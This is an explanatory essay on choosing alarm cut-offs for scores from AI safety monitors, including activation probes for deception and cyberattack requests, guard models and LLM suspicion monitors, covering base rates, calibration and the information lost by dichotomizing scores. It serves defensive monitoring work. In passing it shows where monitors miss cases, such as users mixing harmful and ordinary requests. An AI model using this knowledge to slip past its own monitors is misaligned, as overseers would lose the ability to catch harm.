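# Setting cut-offs for AI safety probes and monitors that output continuous scores

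## How a continuous score becomes an alarm

Companies that run large language models also use monitors to check a model's inputs, outputs or internal workings for signs of harm, such as a user planning a cyberattack with the model's help or a model deceiving the people it works for. Most monitors give each case a score, which is higher the more suspicious the case looks. Someone then has to choose a cut-off (many papers call it a threshold), the score above which an alarm goes off. Doctors make the same kind of choice for diagnostic tests, as do examination boards when they set a pass mark.

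### Three kinds of monitor

An activation probe is a small classifier that takes as input the monitored model's activations, the numbers the model computes at each layer as it processes text. Since the model computes these anyway, the probe adds almost no computation. In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) trained such probes to detect deceptive answers. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and their findings informed the probes that Google runs on its public Gemini models.

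The simplest probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the products and adds a constant. The result is a logit, which can be any number, positive or negative. The sigmoid function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, then squeezes the logit into the range from 0 to 1: a logit of 0 becomes 0.5, a logit of 1.4 becomes 0.8, and a logit of 4.6 becomes 0.99. Kramár and colleagues write the alarm rule as

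$$\sigma(f(X) + b) > \tau,$$

where $X$ stands for the activations, $f$ for the probe, $b$ for the constant and $\tau$ for the cut-off. The sigmoid keeps every case in the same order, so a cut-off of 0.8 on the squeezed score flags the same cases as a cut-off of 1.4 on the logit.

A trained misuse classifier is a separate model that has learned from labelled examples of harmful and harmless text. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) compared all three kinds of monitor on conversations where a bad answer could do serious damage. Its trained classifiers were made by replacing a language model's last layer with one that outputs a single number. Other classifiers, usually called guard models, predict a word such as "safe" or "unsafe". *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues,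 2024) explains how to get a score from them by rescaling the model's logits for the two words into two shares that add up to one. OpenAI's moderation service for developers returns a number between 0 and 1 for each of thirteen categories of content, along with a ready-made yes or no.

The third kind is a general-purpose language model with written instructions to act as a monitor. *Stress Testing Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Against Covert Misalignment* (2026) prompts the monitor to give a suspicion score from 0 to 100 for everything an AI agent did during a task. A score of 50 means complete uncertainty, and the prompt suggests treating the score as the probability that the agent misbehaved. The prompt also instructs the monitor to use the whole range, not just multiples of 5 or 10.

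By default, language models tend to use only a fraction of the numbers on a scale. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, had six models answer test questions and rate their confidence from 0 to 100. Each model used only 15 to 28 of the 101 available numbers, and its three most common numbers made up between 78% and 92% of its ratings. Confidence in one's own answer differs from suspicion of an agent, but if suspicion scores cluster in the same way, the operator has few distinct cut-offs to choose from. For example, if every score is 90, 95 or 100, moving the cut-off from 91 to 94 doesn't change which scores trigger an alarm.

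Guard models' scores can also cluster at a few values. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) describes a guard that writes out its reasoning before its verdict, and 99.8% of its scores were at zero or one. When false alarms were limited to 1% of harmless content, the guard kept only about a tenth of its ability to detect harmful content. McKenzie and colleagues got graded scores from prompted models by comparing the probabilities a model assigned to two continuations, one calling the conversation high-stakes and the other low-stakes, instead of asking it for a number.

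### The running example

An invented monitor illustrates the measures. Its scores on harmless and harmful cases each follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 1. The mean is 0 for harmless cases and 2.5 for harmful ones. The base rate, the share of all cases that are harmful, is one in 10,000. Real scores rarely follow such neat curves, but the base rate is realistic. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.01% of ChatGPT messages show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania.

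The two curves overlap, so every cut-off produces some errors. At 1.25, where they cross, about a tenth of each curve lies on the wrong side.

Suppose the operator sets the cut-off at 2.33 and a million cases come in, 100 of them harmful. Of the harmful cases, 57 score above the cut-off and set off an alarm (true positives), while 43 score below it and don't (false negatives). Of the 999,900 harmless cases, about 10,000 set off an alarm (false positives) and about 990,000 don't (true negatives). All the usual measures are ratios of these four counts.

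The true positive rate, or TPR, is the share of harmful cases that raise an alarm, here 57 out of 100. Doctors call it sensitivity and computer scientists call it recall. The false positive rate, or FPR, is the share of harmless cases that raise an alarm, here 1%. Precision is the share of alarms that come from harmful cases, here 57 out of roughly 10,056, or a little under 0.6%.

| Cut-off | FPR | TPR | Harmful cases caught, of 100 | False alarms per million cases | Precision |
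|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.64 | 5% | 80% | 80 | about 50,000 | 0.16% (1 alarm in 620) |
| 2.33 | 1% | 57% | 57 | about 10,000 | 0.57% (1 alarm in 180) |
| 3.09 | 0.1% | 28% | 28 | about 1,000 | 2.7% (1 alarm in 37) |

Each row is one point on the monitor's receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots TPR against FPR for every possible cut-off. A monitor that scored cases at random would trace the diagonal. The area under the curve (AUROC) summarizes the curve in one number, from 0.5 for random scoring to 1 for perfect separation. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen harmful case outscores a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting half. In the running example, the harmful score minus the harmless score has mean 2.5 and standard deviation $\sqrt{2}$, so the AUROC is $\Phi(2.5/\sqrt{2}) \approx 0.96$, where $\Phi$ gives the share of a standard normal distribution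 below a given value.

One monitor with an AUROC of 0.96 misses 43% of harmful cases at a false positive rate (FPR) of 1%. AUROC averages the detection rate over all FPRs, and few operators would accept most of them. An FPR of 40%, for example, would mean 400,000 false alarms in every million harmless cases.

Real monitors show the same gap. McKenzie and colleagues' best probe had an average AUROC of about 0.92 and caught 43% of high-stakes conversations at an FPR of 1%, while their best language-model monitor caught 55%. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) reports a starker case from a test in which attackers planted instructions in the data that an AI agent reads. One probe had an AUROC of 0.92 but caught none of 38 harmful cases at a cut-off meant to allow 5% false alarms. This is partly because the AUROC described single attempts at a task, whereas the 5% applied to sets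 of ten attempts, which requires a stricter cut-off. Gao had also planned for at least 40 harmful cases and considers the evidence too thin to settle much. The result does show that a probe with a good AUROC can still perform badly at a particular cut-off.

### Rare harm and false alarms

TPR and FPR each look at one kind of case only, so the base rate does not enter into them. Precision mixes the two kinds. With $\pi$ for the base rate,

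$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi \cdot \text{TPR}}{\pi \cdot \text{TPR} + (1-\pi) \cdot \text{FPR}}.$$

At the 2.33 cut-off, the running example's monitor would have a precision of 98% if half of all cases were harmful, but its precision is 0.57% when one in 10,000 is. OpenAI compares this to medical testing, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones if the disease affects one person in 10,000.

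Researchers often publish results from test sets with a much higher proportion of harmful cases than real traffic. McKenzie and colleagues, for example, balanced their test sets half and half. This works well for measuring TPR and FPR, but any precision figure from such a set would be useless for predicting precision on real traffic. The same is true of measures calculated from precision, such as the F1 score, which combines precision and recall.

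Whether a precision of 0.57% is acceptable depends on what each alarm triggers. If each alarm blocks a user, it is very bad, because the monitor blocks about 176 users, almost all of them wrongly, for every harmful request it stops. If each alarm sends the case to a more careful second check, it may be fine, because the monitor has cut a million cases down to about 10,000 and made harm some 57 times as common among them. For half of the alarms to be right while the monitor still catches 57 harmful cases, it could raise only 57 false alarms in a million cases. That is an FPR of about 0.006%, far below the 1% at which researchers commonly test.

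### Why a score of 0.8 need not mean an 80% chance of harm

A score between 0 and 1 can be read as a probability of harm only if it is calibrated, meaning that 80% of the cases scored 0.8 are harmful. This can fail in several ways, the simplest being that the score may measure something other than harm. For example, OpenAI's documentation for its moderation service includes a frame from a war film that scores above 0.8 for violence, which the frame does depict, although nobody has misused anything.

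Many classifiers are also overconfident. Liu and colleagues tested nine guard models by grouping predictions by confidence and comparing each group's average confidence with its share of correct predictions. The average gap, weighted by group size, is the expected calibration error. Even the best models had average errors of 14.4% on users' prompts and 11.4% on models' responses. Those models date from 2024 or earlier, and some newer ones do better. Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, measured 13.8% for Qwen3Guard, which ranked harmful content better than any other guard model in their comparison, and 8.75% for their own. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* reports 4.3% for a guard that outputs only a label, and 1.5% after a simple rescaling of its scores. The test data differ, so these figures are not directly comparable.

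Recent general-purpose models are overconfident too. In Dai and Wang's experiments, Gemini 3.1 Pro was right on only 79% of the questions where it gave its confidence as 100. But McKenzie and colleagues' probes mostly gave scores that were too low, so an operator can't just assume overconfidence and lower every score.

A score that is perfectly calibrated on test data can be badly miscalibrated in use, because the base rate of harmful texts changes. The guard model of Lek and colleagues scores a text by the logarithm of the ratio of how well it fits the label "unsafe" to how well it fits "safe". Applying the sigmoid to this score gives a true probability only if harmful and harmless texts are equally common.

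In the running example, a raw score of 1.80 is about four times as common among harmful cases as among harmless ones. In a test set that is half harmful, the odds of harm at that score are therefore 4 to 1, and a monitor calibrated on that set would report 0.8. In traffic where one case in 10,000 is harmful, the odds are 4 to 9,999, so the chance of harm at the same reported 0.8 is about 0.04%, or one in 2,500.

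An operator who knew the base rate could correct for it by multiplying the odds. But base rates of rare harms are hard to estimate, and OpenAI warns that its own estimates may change materially as its methods improve. Lek and colleagues used a cut-off of 0.5 in their tests partly because the real proportion of harmful cases is often unknown. Their cut-off is therefore a convention for comparing models, and a score above it doesn't mean that harm is more likely than not.

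The position of a cut-off on the scale means little unless the operator knows how many harmful and how many harmless cases score above it. The operator has to learn this from labelled examples, called the cut-setting data. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) gives two cut-offs for each of its classifiers. One balances missed harmful cases against false alarms, and the other is low enough to catch every harmful example in the data.

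### Why anyone has to cut

Raw scores may be enough for logging or ranking cases, but actions are harder to vary by degree, since a reply either reaches the user or does not. According to Gao, an alarm in a system of AI agents can stop the run, escalate the request or call in a human. OpenAI suggests similar uses for its moderation scores: filtering content, sending requests to review and taking action against accounts. However, it advises against treating a score as an automatic decision to block.

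If a reviewer needs five minutes per alarm, the cut-off in the 1% row of the table requires over 800 hours of review per million cases. The cut-off in the 0.1% row requires under 90 hours but misses 29 more harmful cases.

Anyone who sets a cut-off therefore has three things to work out. The first is what information the cut-off discards, since a case that scores 2.4 and a case that scores 5 become the same alarm. The second is where to put it, whether by weighing the harm of false alarms against the harm of missed cases, by setting a limit on false alarms, or by asking experts to judge. The third is when to revise it, because a cut-off that was right when it was chosen may not stay right. OpenAI, for example, plans to keep upgrading the model behind its moderation service, and tells developers who have built their own rules on its scores that they may need to recalibrate those rules over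 time.

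## What is lost when a score is cut in two

In the running example, cases that score 5 and 2.4 raise the same alarm at a cut-off of 2.33, but the first has a 54% chance of being harmful and the second about 0.18%. A case that scores 2.3 raises no alarm, although its chance of being harmful, 0.14%, is almost the same as that of the case at 2.4.

Statisticians use the term dichotomization for replacing a continuous score with one of two values, and many of them strongly advise against it. How much useful information it loses depends on what the operator does with the result. It can lose none when the operator makes one yes-or-no decision about one case, but it loses a lot when the operator keeps only the flags and later wants to track changes in traffic or add up the evidence about a user.

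### Splitting at the middle

Correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two quantities rise and fall together. *The Cost of Dichotomization* (Cohen, 1983) gives the classical result for two normally distributed quantities with correlation $r$. If one of them is replaced with a label, "high" or "low", depending on which side of its mean it falls, the correlation shrinks to $0.798r$. The square of the correlation, which is the share of the variation in one quantity that the other accounts for, falls to about 64% of its original value.

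Cohen also calculated that, with a true correlation of 0.30 and 80 cases, a standard significance test has a 78% chance of detecting the relationship. Splitting the scores at the mean lowers that chance to 57%, which the full scores would give with only 50 cases. The split is therefore equivalent to discarding 30 of the 80 cases, or 38%. MacCallum, Zhang and colleagues (2002), in *On the Practice of Dichotomization of Quantitative Variables*, put the loss at 36%, the figure later authors usually quote. *Accuracy Standards for AI at Work vs. Personal Life* (2026), a survey of AI users, expresses the same loss as a larger sample requirement, with a study needing about 1.57 times as many cases for the same statistical power after a median split.

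In a small sample, chance can hide the loss. MacCallum and colleagues simulated 10,000 samples of 50 cases each, with a true correlation of 0.10. In 41% of the samples, the correlation was higher after the split than before. With a true correlation of 0.50, this happened in 10% of samples. A better result after splitting the data may therefore be due to chance.

The 36% figure holds for normal distributions and a straight-line relationship. Cohen expected the loss to be somewhat smaller in real data, but it can be larger. Royston, Altman and Sauerbrei (2006), in *Dichotomizing continuous predictors in multiple regression*, cite a result for the exponential distribution, which has many low values and a long tail of high ones. Splitting such a variable at its median is 48% as efficient as using its full values.

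Morera, Dane’el and colleagues (2023), in *Discretizing continuous variables in nutrition and obesity research*, found an even bigger loss. They gave 612 people a health literacy test scored from 0 to 9. The scores accounted for 8.8% of the variation in how accurately people read nutrition labels, but only 2.0% when split into 6 or below and 7 or above. By the formula for normal curves, a split in those proportions should have reduced the figure only to about 5.1%. The rest of the loss probably occurred because the relationship was curved. Accuracy rose with literacy up to a score of 5, levelled off at 6 and 7, and then fell. Most of the rise was among people below the split, who were all put in the same group.

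### Cuts near the top of the scale

Monitors rarely flag half of all cases, so the median split understates their problem. For a cut at any point $c$ on a normal curve, the efficiency of the two-way label compared with the full score is

$$E = \frac{\varphi(c)^2}{p(1-p)},$$

where $\varphi(c)$ is the height of the curve at the cut and $p$ is the share of cases above it. The square root of $E$ is the factor by which the correlation shrinks.

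An operator can also use the formula to judge how well flags reveal a change in traffic. Suppose every score rises by a small amount $\delta$, perhaps because users have started to write longer prompts. The average of $n$ scores also rises by $\delta$, and its standard deviation is $1/\sqrt{n}$. The share of flagged cases rises by about $\delta\varphi(c)$, because only cases within $\delta$ below the cut-off change label. The standard deviation of that share is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. Dividing each rise by the matching standard deviation and squaring gives $n\delta^2$ for the average and $n\delta^2\varphi(c)^2/(p(1-p))$ for the flags. The ratio of the two is $E$.

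| Cut-off | Share of cases above it | Efficiency compared with the average score | Cases needed, as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 64% | 1.6 |
| 1.00 | 16% | 44% | 2.3 |
| 1.64 | 5% | 22% | 4.5 |
| 2.33 | 1% | 7% | 14 |
| 3.09 | 0.1% | 1.1% | 88 |

If the cut-off flags the top 1% of scores, an operator who counts flags needs about 14 times as many cases to detect a small shift in scores as one who tracks the average score. For example, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise of 0.02 standard deviations, an operator needs about 20,000 cases when tracking the average and about 265,000 when counting flags.

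An operator with millions of cases a day can tolerate this loss. Frøslie, Røislien and colleagues (2010) similarly report in *Categorisation of continuous exposure variables revisited* that a study of 25,505 pregnant women was large enough to keep sufficient power after its researchers sorted body mass index into categories. But with a 14-fold loss, the operator of a small deployment might find out months later that scores have drifted.

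### When only a few cases change

The formula assumes that all scores move a little. When misuse increases, however, nearly all traffic usually stays the same and a few high-scoring cases appear. *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects* (2014) writes such a mixture as $(1-\varepsilon)F + \varepsilon G$. In the running example, $F$ is the curve for harmless scores, $G$ is the curve for harmful ones, and $\varepsilon$ is the base rate of one in 10,000.

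Here counting flags works better than tracking the average. The harmful cases raise the average score by $2.5\varepsilon$. With a cut-off of 2.33 they raise the flagged share by $(0.569 - 0.010)\varepsilon$, the difference between the true and false positive rates times $\varepsilon$. Squaring each rise and dividing by the variance of a single case gives

$$\text{average: } (2.5\varepsilon)^2 = 6.25\varepsilon^2, \qquad \text{flags: } \frac{(0.559\varepsilon)^2}{0.0099} \approx 31.6\varepsilon^2.$$

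Counting flags is about five times as efficient as averaging the scores, because the count ignores most of the random variation among ordinary harmless scores, while the average includes all of it. The median split, which was the best cut for detecting a general shift, does badly here, with a value of about $0.98\varepsilon^2$.

Counting flags still makes poor use of the scores. The best method weights each score according to how much more common it is among harmful cases than among harmless ones, so a score of 5 counts for far more than a score of 2.4. At the example's base rate, this method is about eight times as efficient as counting flags. To detect the harmful cases reliably, an operator would need roughly 125 million cases with the average, 25 million with flags and 3 million with the best weights. A cut-off of 4 would raise the efficiency of counting flags to about half that of the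 best method, but it would catch only 7% of harmful cases, so few operators would choose it for their alarms.

The best weights depend on what harmful scores look like, which the operator may not know. Higher criticism avoids this problem by trying every possible cut-off. At each one, it compares the number of cases above the cut-off with the number that harmless traffic alone would produce, measures the excess in standard deviations, and keeps the largest excess. *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures* (2004) proves that in very large samples this succeeds wherever the best test designed for the particular mixture of harmless and harmful scores would. The method works only if the operator has stored the scores.

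All these methods also require very precise knowledge of harmless traffic. In the example, the harmful cases raise the flagged share from 1% to about 1.0056%. If all harmless scores drifted upward by 0.002 standard deviations, the share would rise by the same amount. An operator would have to look at some of the flagged cases to tell whether harmful cases or drift caused the rise.

### Ten near misses from one user

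Flags also lose information when the same user comes back many times. Suppose a user sends ten requests that each score 2.0. None reaches the cut-off of 2.33, so there is no alarm.

To measure the evidence in a score, statisticians divide the height of the harmful curve at that score by the height of the harmless curve. This is the likelihood ratio. In the running example its logarithm is

$$\ln\frac{g(x)}{f(x)} = 2.5x - 3.125,$$

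which for a score of 2.0 is 1.875. A score of 2.0 is therefore about 6.5 times as common among harmful requests as among harmless ones, which is weak evidence when only one request in 10,000 is harmful. But the likelihood ratios of independent scores multiply, so their logarithms add up. Ten scores of 2.0 have a total of 18.75, a likelihood ratio of about 140 million. If one user in 10,000 sent only harmful requests and the others sent none, the odds that this user was harmful would be about 14,000 to 1.

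An operator who had kept only the flags would conclude the opposite. A score below 2.33 is some evidence that a request is harmless, since 99% of harmless requests score below it and only 43% of harmful ones do. Ten such scores in a row have a total log likelihood ratio of −8.3, so the operator would put the odds that this user is harmful about 4,000 times lower than for a user with no history.

This example is extreme, because a user who sent ten harmful requests would stay below 2.33 every time only about once in 4,500 tries. At the stricter cut-off of 3.09, this would happen about once in 26 tries. On average, a flagged-or-not label at 2.33 preserves about 62% of the evidence that a full score gives against a harmful user, but only 25% of the evidence that would clear a harmless one.

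The assumption of independence is a bigger problem for the sum. A security researcher might score about 2.0 on every request because of the subject, in which case the tenth score adds little to the first. If scores from the same user have a correlation of $\rho$, both among harmful users and among harmless users, the total for ten scores must be divided by $1 + 9\rho$. With $\rho = 0.5$, the total falls from 18.75 to 3.4, and the chance that the user is harmful is about 0.3%. An operator therefore needs to estimate $\rho$ before acting on a sum, which is much easier with stored scores.

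The simple sum also assumes that a harmful user's requests are all harmful. An ordinary request that scores 0 subtracts 3.125 from the total, so six of them would cancel out the ten suspicious ones. Someone who mixes harmful requests with everyday ones could therefore easily avoid detection, and an operator would need a better model of how such people behave to catch them.

### The dispute over dichotomization

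Doctors and psychologists have dichotomized their data for decades, against the advice of most statisticians who have written about it. Altman and Royston (2006), in *The cost of dichotomising continuous variables*, accept that labels such as "hypertensive" help in the clinic but see no need for them when analyzing research data. *Reporting recommendations for tumor marker prognostic studies (REMARK)*, a guide for cancer researchers, also accepts categories for making decisions but calls them unnecessary for statistical analysis. Harrell (2004) recommends fitting a smooth curve instead of sorting values into groups. Senn (2003) argues that dichotomization wastes "both resources and lives" because it makes clinical trials much bigger than they need to be.

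A trial of the drug azathioprine for a liver disease shows how a split can change a study's conclusion. Royston and colleagues reanalysed its data on 207 patients, 105 of whom had died. Bilirubin, a blood measure that strongly predicts death in this disease, happened to differ between the drug and placebo groups, so a fair comparison had to adjust for it. When they adjusted for bilirubin split at its median, the estimated death rate on the drug was 0.76 times that on placebo, and the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.17). When they kept bilirubin continuous, the estimate was 0.61 and the difference was significant (p = 0.014). They describe the imbalance in bilirubin between the groups as rather extreme.

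In the same study, the model with continuous measures explained 61% of the variation in survival, and the model with median splits explained 47%. The c-index, the equivalent of AUROC for survival data, differed much less, at 0.81 and 0.78. A developer who compared two monitors by AUROC alone could miss a similar loss.

The largest collection of evidence is a recent study of 21,435 randomized trials by Erik van Zwet, Senn and Harrell, which van Zwet describes in *The stupidity, the criminal vandalism, the wanton destruction of information* (2026). Two thirds of the trials had a yes-or-no outcome. These trials had more patients on average than trials with a numerical outcome, yet their estimates were less precise and fewer of their results were statistically significant. This fits the theory, but some outcomes, such as death, are yes-or-no by nature, so a comparison between different trials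 can't show how much of the gap comes from dichotomizing numerical outcomes.

The advice has had limited effect. MacCallum and colleagues reviewed 958 articles in three psychology journals and found dichotomized measures in 110, but only 22 of those articles gave a reason. *Poor handling of continuous predictors in clinical prediction models using logistic regression* reviewed 118 medical studies. In 67 of them, the researchers sorted at least one continuous measure into categories, and 56 of the 67 gave no reason.

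Those who do give reasons often mention simplicity. Frøslie and colleagues, who advise against categories, list their attractions: they seem robust, are easy to present, and resemble the decisions clinicians make. MacCallum and colleagues argue that a correlation is no harder to report than a difference between two groups. *Review of guidance papers on regression modeling in statistical series* found that advice differs, with several authors recommending categories when the relationship with the outcome is not a straight line. But two categories can't reveal a curve, as the health literacy example shows, so this is at most an argument for using more than two.

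A better argument for fixed cuts is that models can be unreliable when the event they predict is rare. In *Cumulative Frameworks as a Pragmatic Alternative to Multivariable Modeling*, Vîrtosu, Crișan and colleagues (2026) discuss a heart unit where 16 of 870 patients caught an infection. A common rule of thumb is to have about ten events for each factor in a model, but with four risk factors they had only four infections per factor. A few different patients could therefore have changed the factors' estimated weights a great deal. They instead give one point for each factor present: diabetes, a urinary catheter, a stay of more than five days, and a heart that pumps out less than 40% of its blood with each beat. They chose the five-day and 40% limits in advance because picking the best-looking cut-offs from so little data would introduce its own bias.

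Monitor developers often have few harmful examples too, so the worry about unstable weights applies to them. That worry is a reason to fix the weights in advance, which can be done without cutting the measurements. Length of stay and pumping strength could have stayed continuous, with fixed weights. Vîrtosu and colleagues didn't test this alternative. They present their points as a rough guide to risk and don't claim that the points predict infections better.

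According to MacCallum and colleagues, the most common defence of splitting scores may be that people fall into two groups. They doubt this for traits such as anxiety, and ask researchers to test for groups before assuming them. The defence is more plausible for monitors, because a request for help with a cyberattack may well differ in kind from an ordinary coding question. Even so, a cut-off can't separate the two groups cleanly when their scores overlap. In the running example, harmful and harmless requests are separate groups by definition, but 43% of the harmful ones score below 2.33.

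The remaining defence of cutting a score in two is that decisions are often yes or no anyway. Critics agree, but recommend making the cut as late as possible.

### Making the cut last

Royston and colleagues advise researchers to combine all the continuous measures into one risk score, and only then use that score to divide patients into groups. An operator with two monitors must likewise choose whether to combine their scores before applying a cut-off or to apply a cut-off to each score separately. Suppose both monitors are as good as the one in the running example and make their errors independently, and the operator accepts false alarms on 1% of harmless cases.

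| Rule | Harmful cases caught |
|---|---|
| Alarm if either monitor's score is above its own cut-off | 72% |
| Alarm if both monitors' scores are above their own cut-offs | 79% |
| Add the two scores, then apply one cut-off to the sum | 89% |

The "either" rule misses a harmful case when both scores fall just short of their cut-offs of about 2.58. The "both" rule has lower cut-offs, about 1.28 each, but misses a harmful case when one score is very high and the other is slightly too low. Adding the scores catches both kinds of case, because two fairly high scores give a high total, and a very high score can make up for a lower one. Once each monitor has reduced its score to a flag, the operator can no longer tell strong evidence from weak.

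A cut on the final score, by contrast, can keep everything the operator needs to decide whether to block a request. Suppose the operator wants to block every request whose chance of harm is above some level, say 1%. If a higher score always means a higher chance of harm, these are exactly the requests that score above a certain point, about 3.1 in the running example. With the cut there, an operator who saw only the flags would block the same requests as one who saw the full scores. The difference between a score of 3.2 and a score of 5 doesn't matter for this decision, because the operator would block both requests.

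This works only if higher scores always mean stronger evidence of harm. If harmful scores in the running example had a standard deviation of 0.5 instead of 1, the evidence of harm would be strongest at a score of about 3.3 and would weaken above it. A real monitor might have this problem if news reports about cyberattacks scored higher than requests to carry one out. No single cut-off would then pick out the right cases. An operator can check for this by sorting labelled examples by score and seeing whether the share of harmful ones keeps rising, although there may be few examples at the top of the scale.

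The argument also covers only one decision with two options. If reviewers have time for only some of the alarms, they should look at the request that scored 5 before the one that scored 3.2, and they need the scores to do that. An operator who wants more than two levels of response also needs the scores.

It makes sense to store the score of every case, including those that raise no alarm. *Role of the Proportional Odds Assumption for the Analysis of Ordinal Outcomes*, which is about trials in neurology, points out that nobody can recover the original scale from a two-way label. An operator who has the scores can work out the flags, add up the evidence about a user, or see how many alarms a different cut-off would have raised last month. With only the flags, the operator would have to rerun the monitor on all the old cases, if the company had kept them.

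## Choosing a cut-off from the ROC curve and the costs of errors

Moving along a monitor's ROC curve trades missed harmful cases for false alarms. Choosing a cut-off therefore means deciding how many false alarms one avoided miss is worth. Two popular rules use only the curve, but each implicitly sets this number, sometimes at a strange value when harm is rare.

### Rules that use only the curve

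Youden's index (1950) is the true positive rate (TPR) minus the false positive rate (FPR), and Youden's rule picks the cut-off that maximises it. A small reduction in the cut-off raises the TPR in proportion to the height of the harmful curve at that point, and the FPR in proportion to the height of the harmless curve. In the running example, lowering the cut-off increases the index until the cut-off reaches 1.25, where the two curves cross. The monitor then catches 89.4% of harmful cases and raises false alarms on 10.6% of harmless ones.

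The other rule picks the point on the ROC curve closest to the plot's top-left corner, where a perfect monitor would be. In the running example this again gives a cut-off of 1.25, because the two score curves have the same shape. *Methods of determining optimal cut-point of diagnostic biomarkers*, a review of such rules, also notes that the two give similar results for normal curves with equal spread. They give different cut-offs when the spreads differ. If harmful scores had a standard deviation of 1.5, Youden's index would put the cut-off at 1.23 and the corner rule would put it at about 1.10, with an FPR of 13.7% instead of 10.9%. The corner rule squares both error rates before adding them, so the weight it gives each error depends on how common that type of error already is. An operator is unlikely to weigh errors this way.

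Neither rule uses the base rate, which has been part of their appeal. Smits (2010), in *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio*, quotes Youden's original description, in which the index "assumes false positives to be as undesirable as false negatives" and doesn't depend on the relative sizes of the two groups. Smits shows that both can be true only when half of all cases are positive.

In the running example of a million cases, raising TPR by one percentage point catches one more harmful case, while raising FPR by one point adds 9,999 false alarms. Youden's index weights the two points equally, so anyone who uses it here treats one miss as 9,999 times as bad as one false alarm.

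Smits illustrates this with 120 imaginary people and a test that has the same TPR and FPR in two populations, one with 25% of people ill and the other with 75%. Youden's index picks the same cut-off in both. This treats missing an ill person as three times as bad as wrongly diagnosing a healthy one in the first population, but only a third as bad in the second. Smits finds it hard to imagine that an oncologist would consider a missed lung cancer worse in women than in men because fewer women have the disease.

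However, Smits objects only to using the index by default. When a disease is rare and a positive result only sends someone to a doctor, it can be reasonable to treat a miss as far worse than a false alarm. The same is true of a monitor whose alarms trigger an automatic check that uses few resources. If alarms block users or take up reviewers' time, an operator would need a good reason to treat one miss as equal to 9,999 false alarms.

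### The cost rule

Decision theory starts from the costs instead. Let $C_{FA}$ be the cost of a false alarm, $C_M$ the cost of a miss, and $p$ the chance that a case with score $x$ is harmful. For now, correct decisions cost nothing. Raising an alarm then has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,C_{FA}$, and staying silent has an expected cost of $p\,C_M$. The alarm is the cheaper choice when

$$\frac{p}{1-p} > \frac{C_{FA}}{C_M}.$$

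By Bayes' theorem, the odds on the left equal the odds of harm before anyone sees the score, $\pi/(1-\pi)$, multiplied by the likelihood ratio of the score, $g(x)/f(x)$. Moving the base rate $\pi$ to the other side gives the cost rule:

$$\frac{g(x)}{f(x)} > \frac{C_{FA}}{C_M}\cdot\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}.$$

The likelihood ratio at a cut-off is also the slope of the ROC curve there. An operator can therefore find the best cut-off at the point where the slope equals the right-hand side. Maximizing Youden's index always gives the point where the slope is 1.

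If the score is a calibrated probability, the operator needs neither the curves nor the base rate. Solving the first inequality for $p$ gives

$$p > \frac{C_{FA}}{C_{FA}+C_M}.$$

When a miss costs 1,000 times as much as a false alarm, the right-hand side is 1/1001, so the operator should raise an alarm at any chance of harm above about 0.1%. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) scales the two costs so that they add up to one, which makes the best cut-off equal to the cost of a false alarm. It can be right to raise an alarm on a case that is almost certainly harmless. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, regards such choices as the essence of the method. For example, a bank can be right to refuse a large card payment that is most likely legitimate.

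In the running example the logarithm of the likelihood ratio is $2.5x - 3.125$. If a miss costs $R$ times as much as a false alarm, the best cut-off is

$$c = 1.25 + 0.4\,\ln\frac{9{,}999}{R}.$$

| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Cut-off | Chance of harm at the cut-off | FPR | Harmful cases caught, of 100 | False alarms per million cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9,999 | 1.25 | 1 in 10,000 | 10.6% | 89 | about 106,000 |
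| 1,000 | 2.17 | about 1 in 1,000 | 1.5% | 63 | about 15,000 |
| 100 | 3.09 | about 1 in 100 | 0.1% | 28 | about 1,000 |
| 10 | 4.01 | 1 in 11 | 0.003% | 7 | about 30 |
| 1 | 4.93 | 1 in 2 | 0.00004% | fewer than 1 | fewer than 1 |

Suppose a miss is really 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm. At the cut-off of 2.17, a million cases produce about 15,000 false alarms and 37 misses, which together are as bad as 52,000 false alarms. At Youden's cut-off of 1.25, the total is equivalent to about 116,000 false alarms. With no monitor, the operator would miss all 100 harmful cases, which is equivalent to 100,000 false alarms. The monitor is therefore useful at 2.17, but at Youden's cut-off it does more harm than it prevents. In this example, a monitor with the cut-off at 1.25 is better than no monitor only if a miss is more than about 1,200 times as bad as a false alarm.

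The bottom row, where both errors count equally, describes an operator who only wants as many correct decisions as possible. Such an operator would almost never raise an alarm, since a monitor that flags nothing is right 99.99% of the time. Accuracy, the share of correct decisions, is still a very common measure. Flores and colleagues used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three 2024 machine-learning conferences. At two of the conferences, more than half of the papers that evaluated yes-or-no classifiers used accuracy.

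A tenfold change in $R$ moves the cut-off by 0.92, and a tenfold change in the base rate moves it by almost exactly the same amount. When harm is rare, $R$ and the base rate affect the cut-off only through their product, which is the average harm per case if the operator ignored every alarm. If one operator thinks attacks are ten times rarer but ten times worse than another operator does, both should choose the same cut-off.

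### Scores that are not probabilities

The rule for calibrated scores can give a badly wrong cut-off if the monitor was calibrated at a different base rate from the one in deployment. Suppose the running example's monitor was calibrated on a test set in which half the examples are harmful. An operator with $R = 1{,}000$ should then put the cut-off at 0.91 on the monitor's own scale. The cut-off of 0.001 that the rule gives would flag nearly everything.

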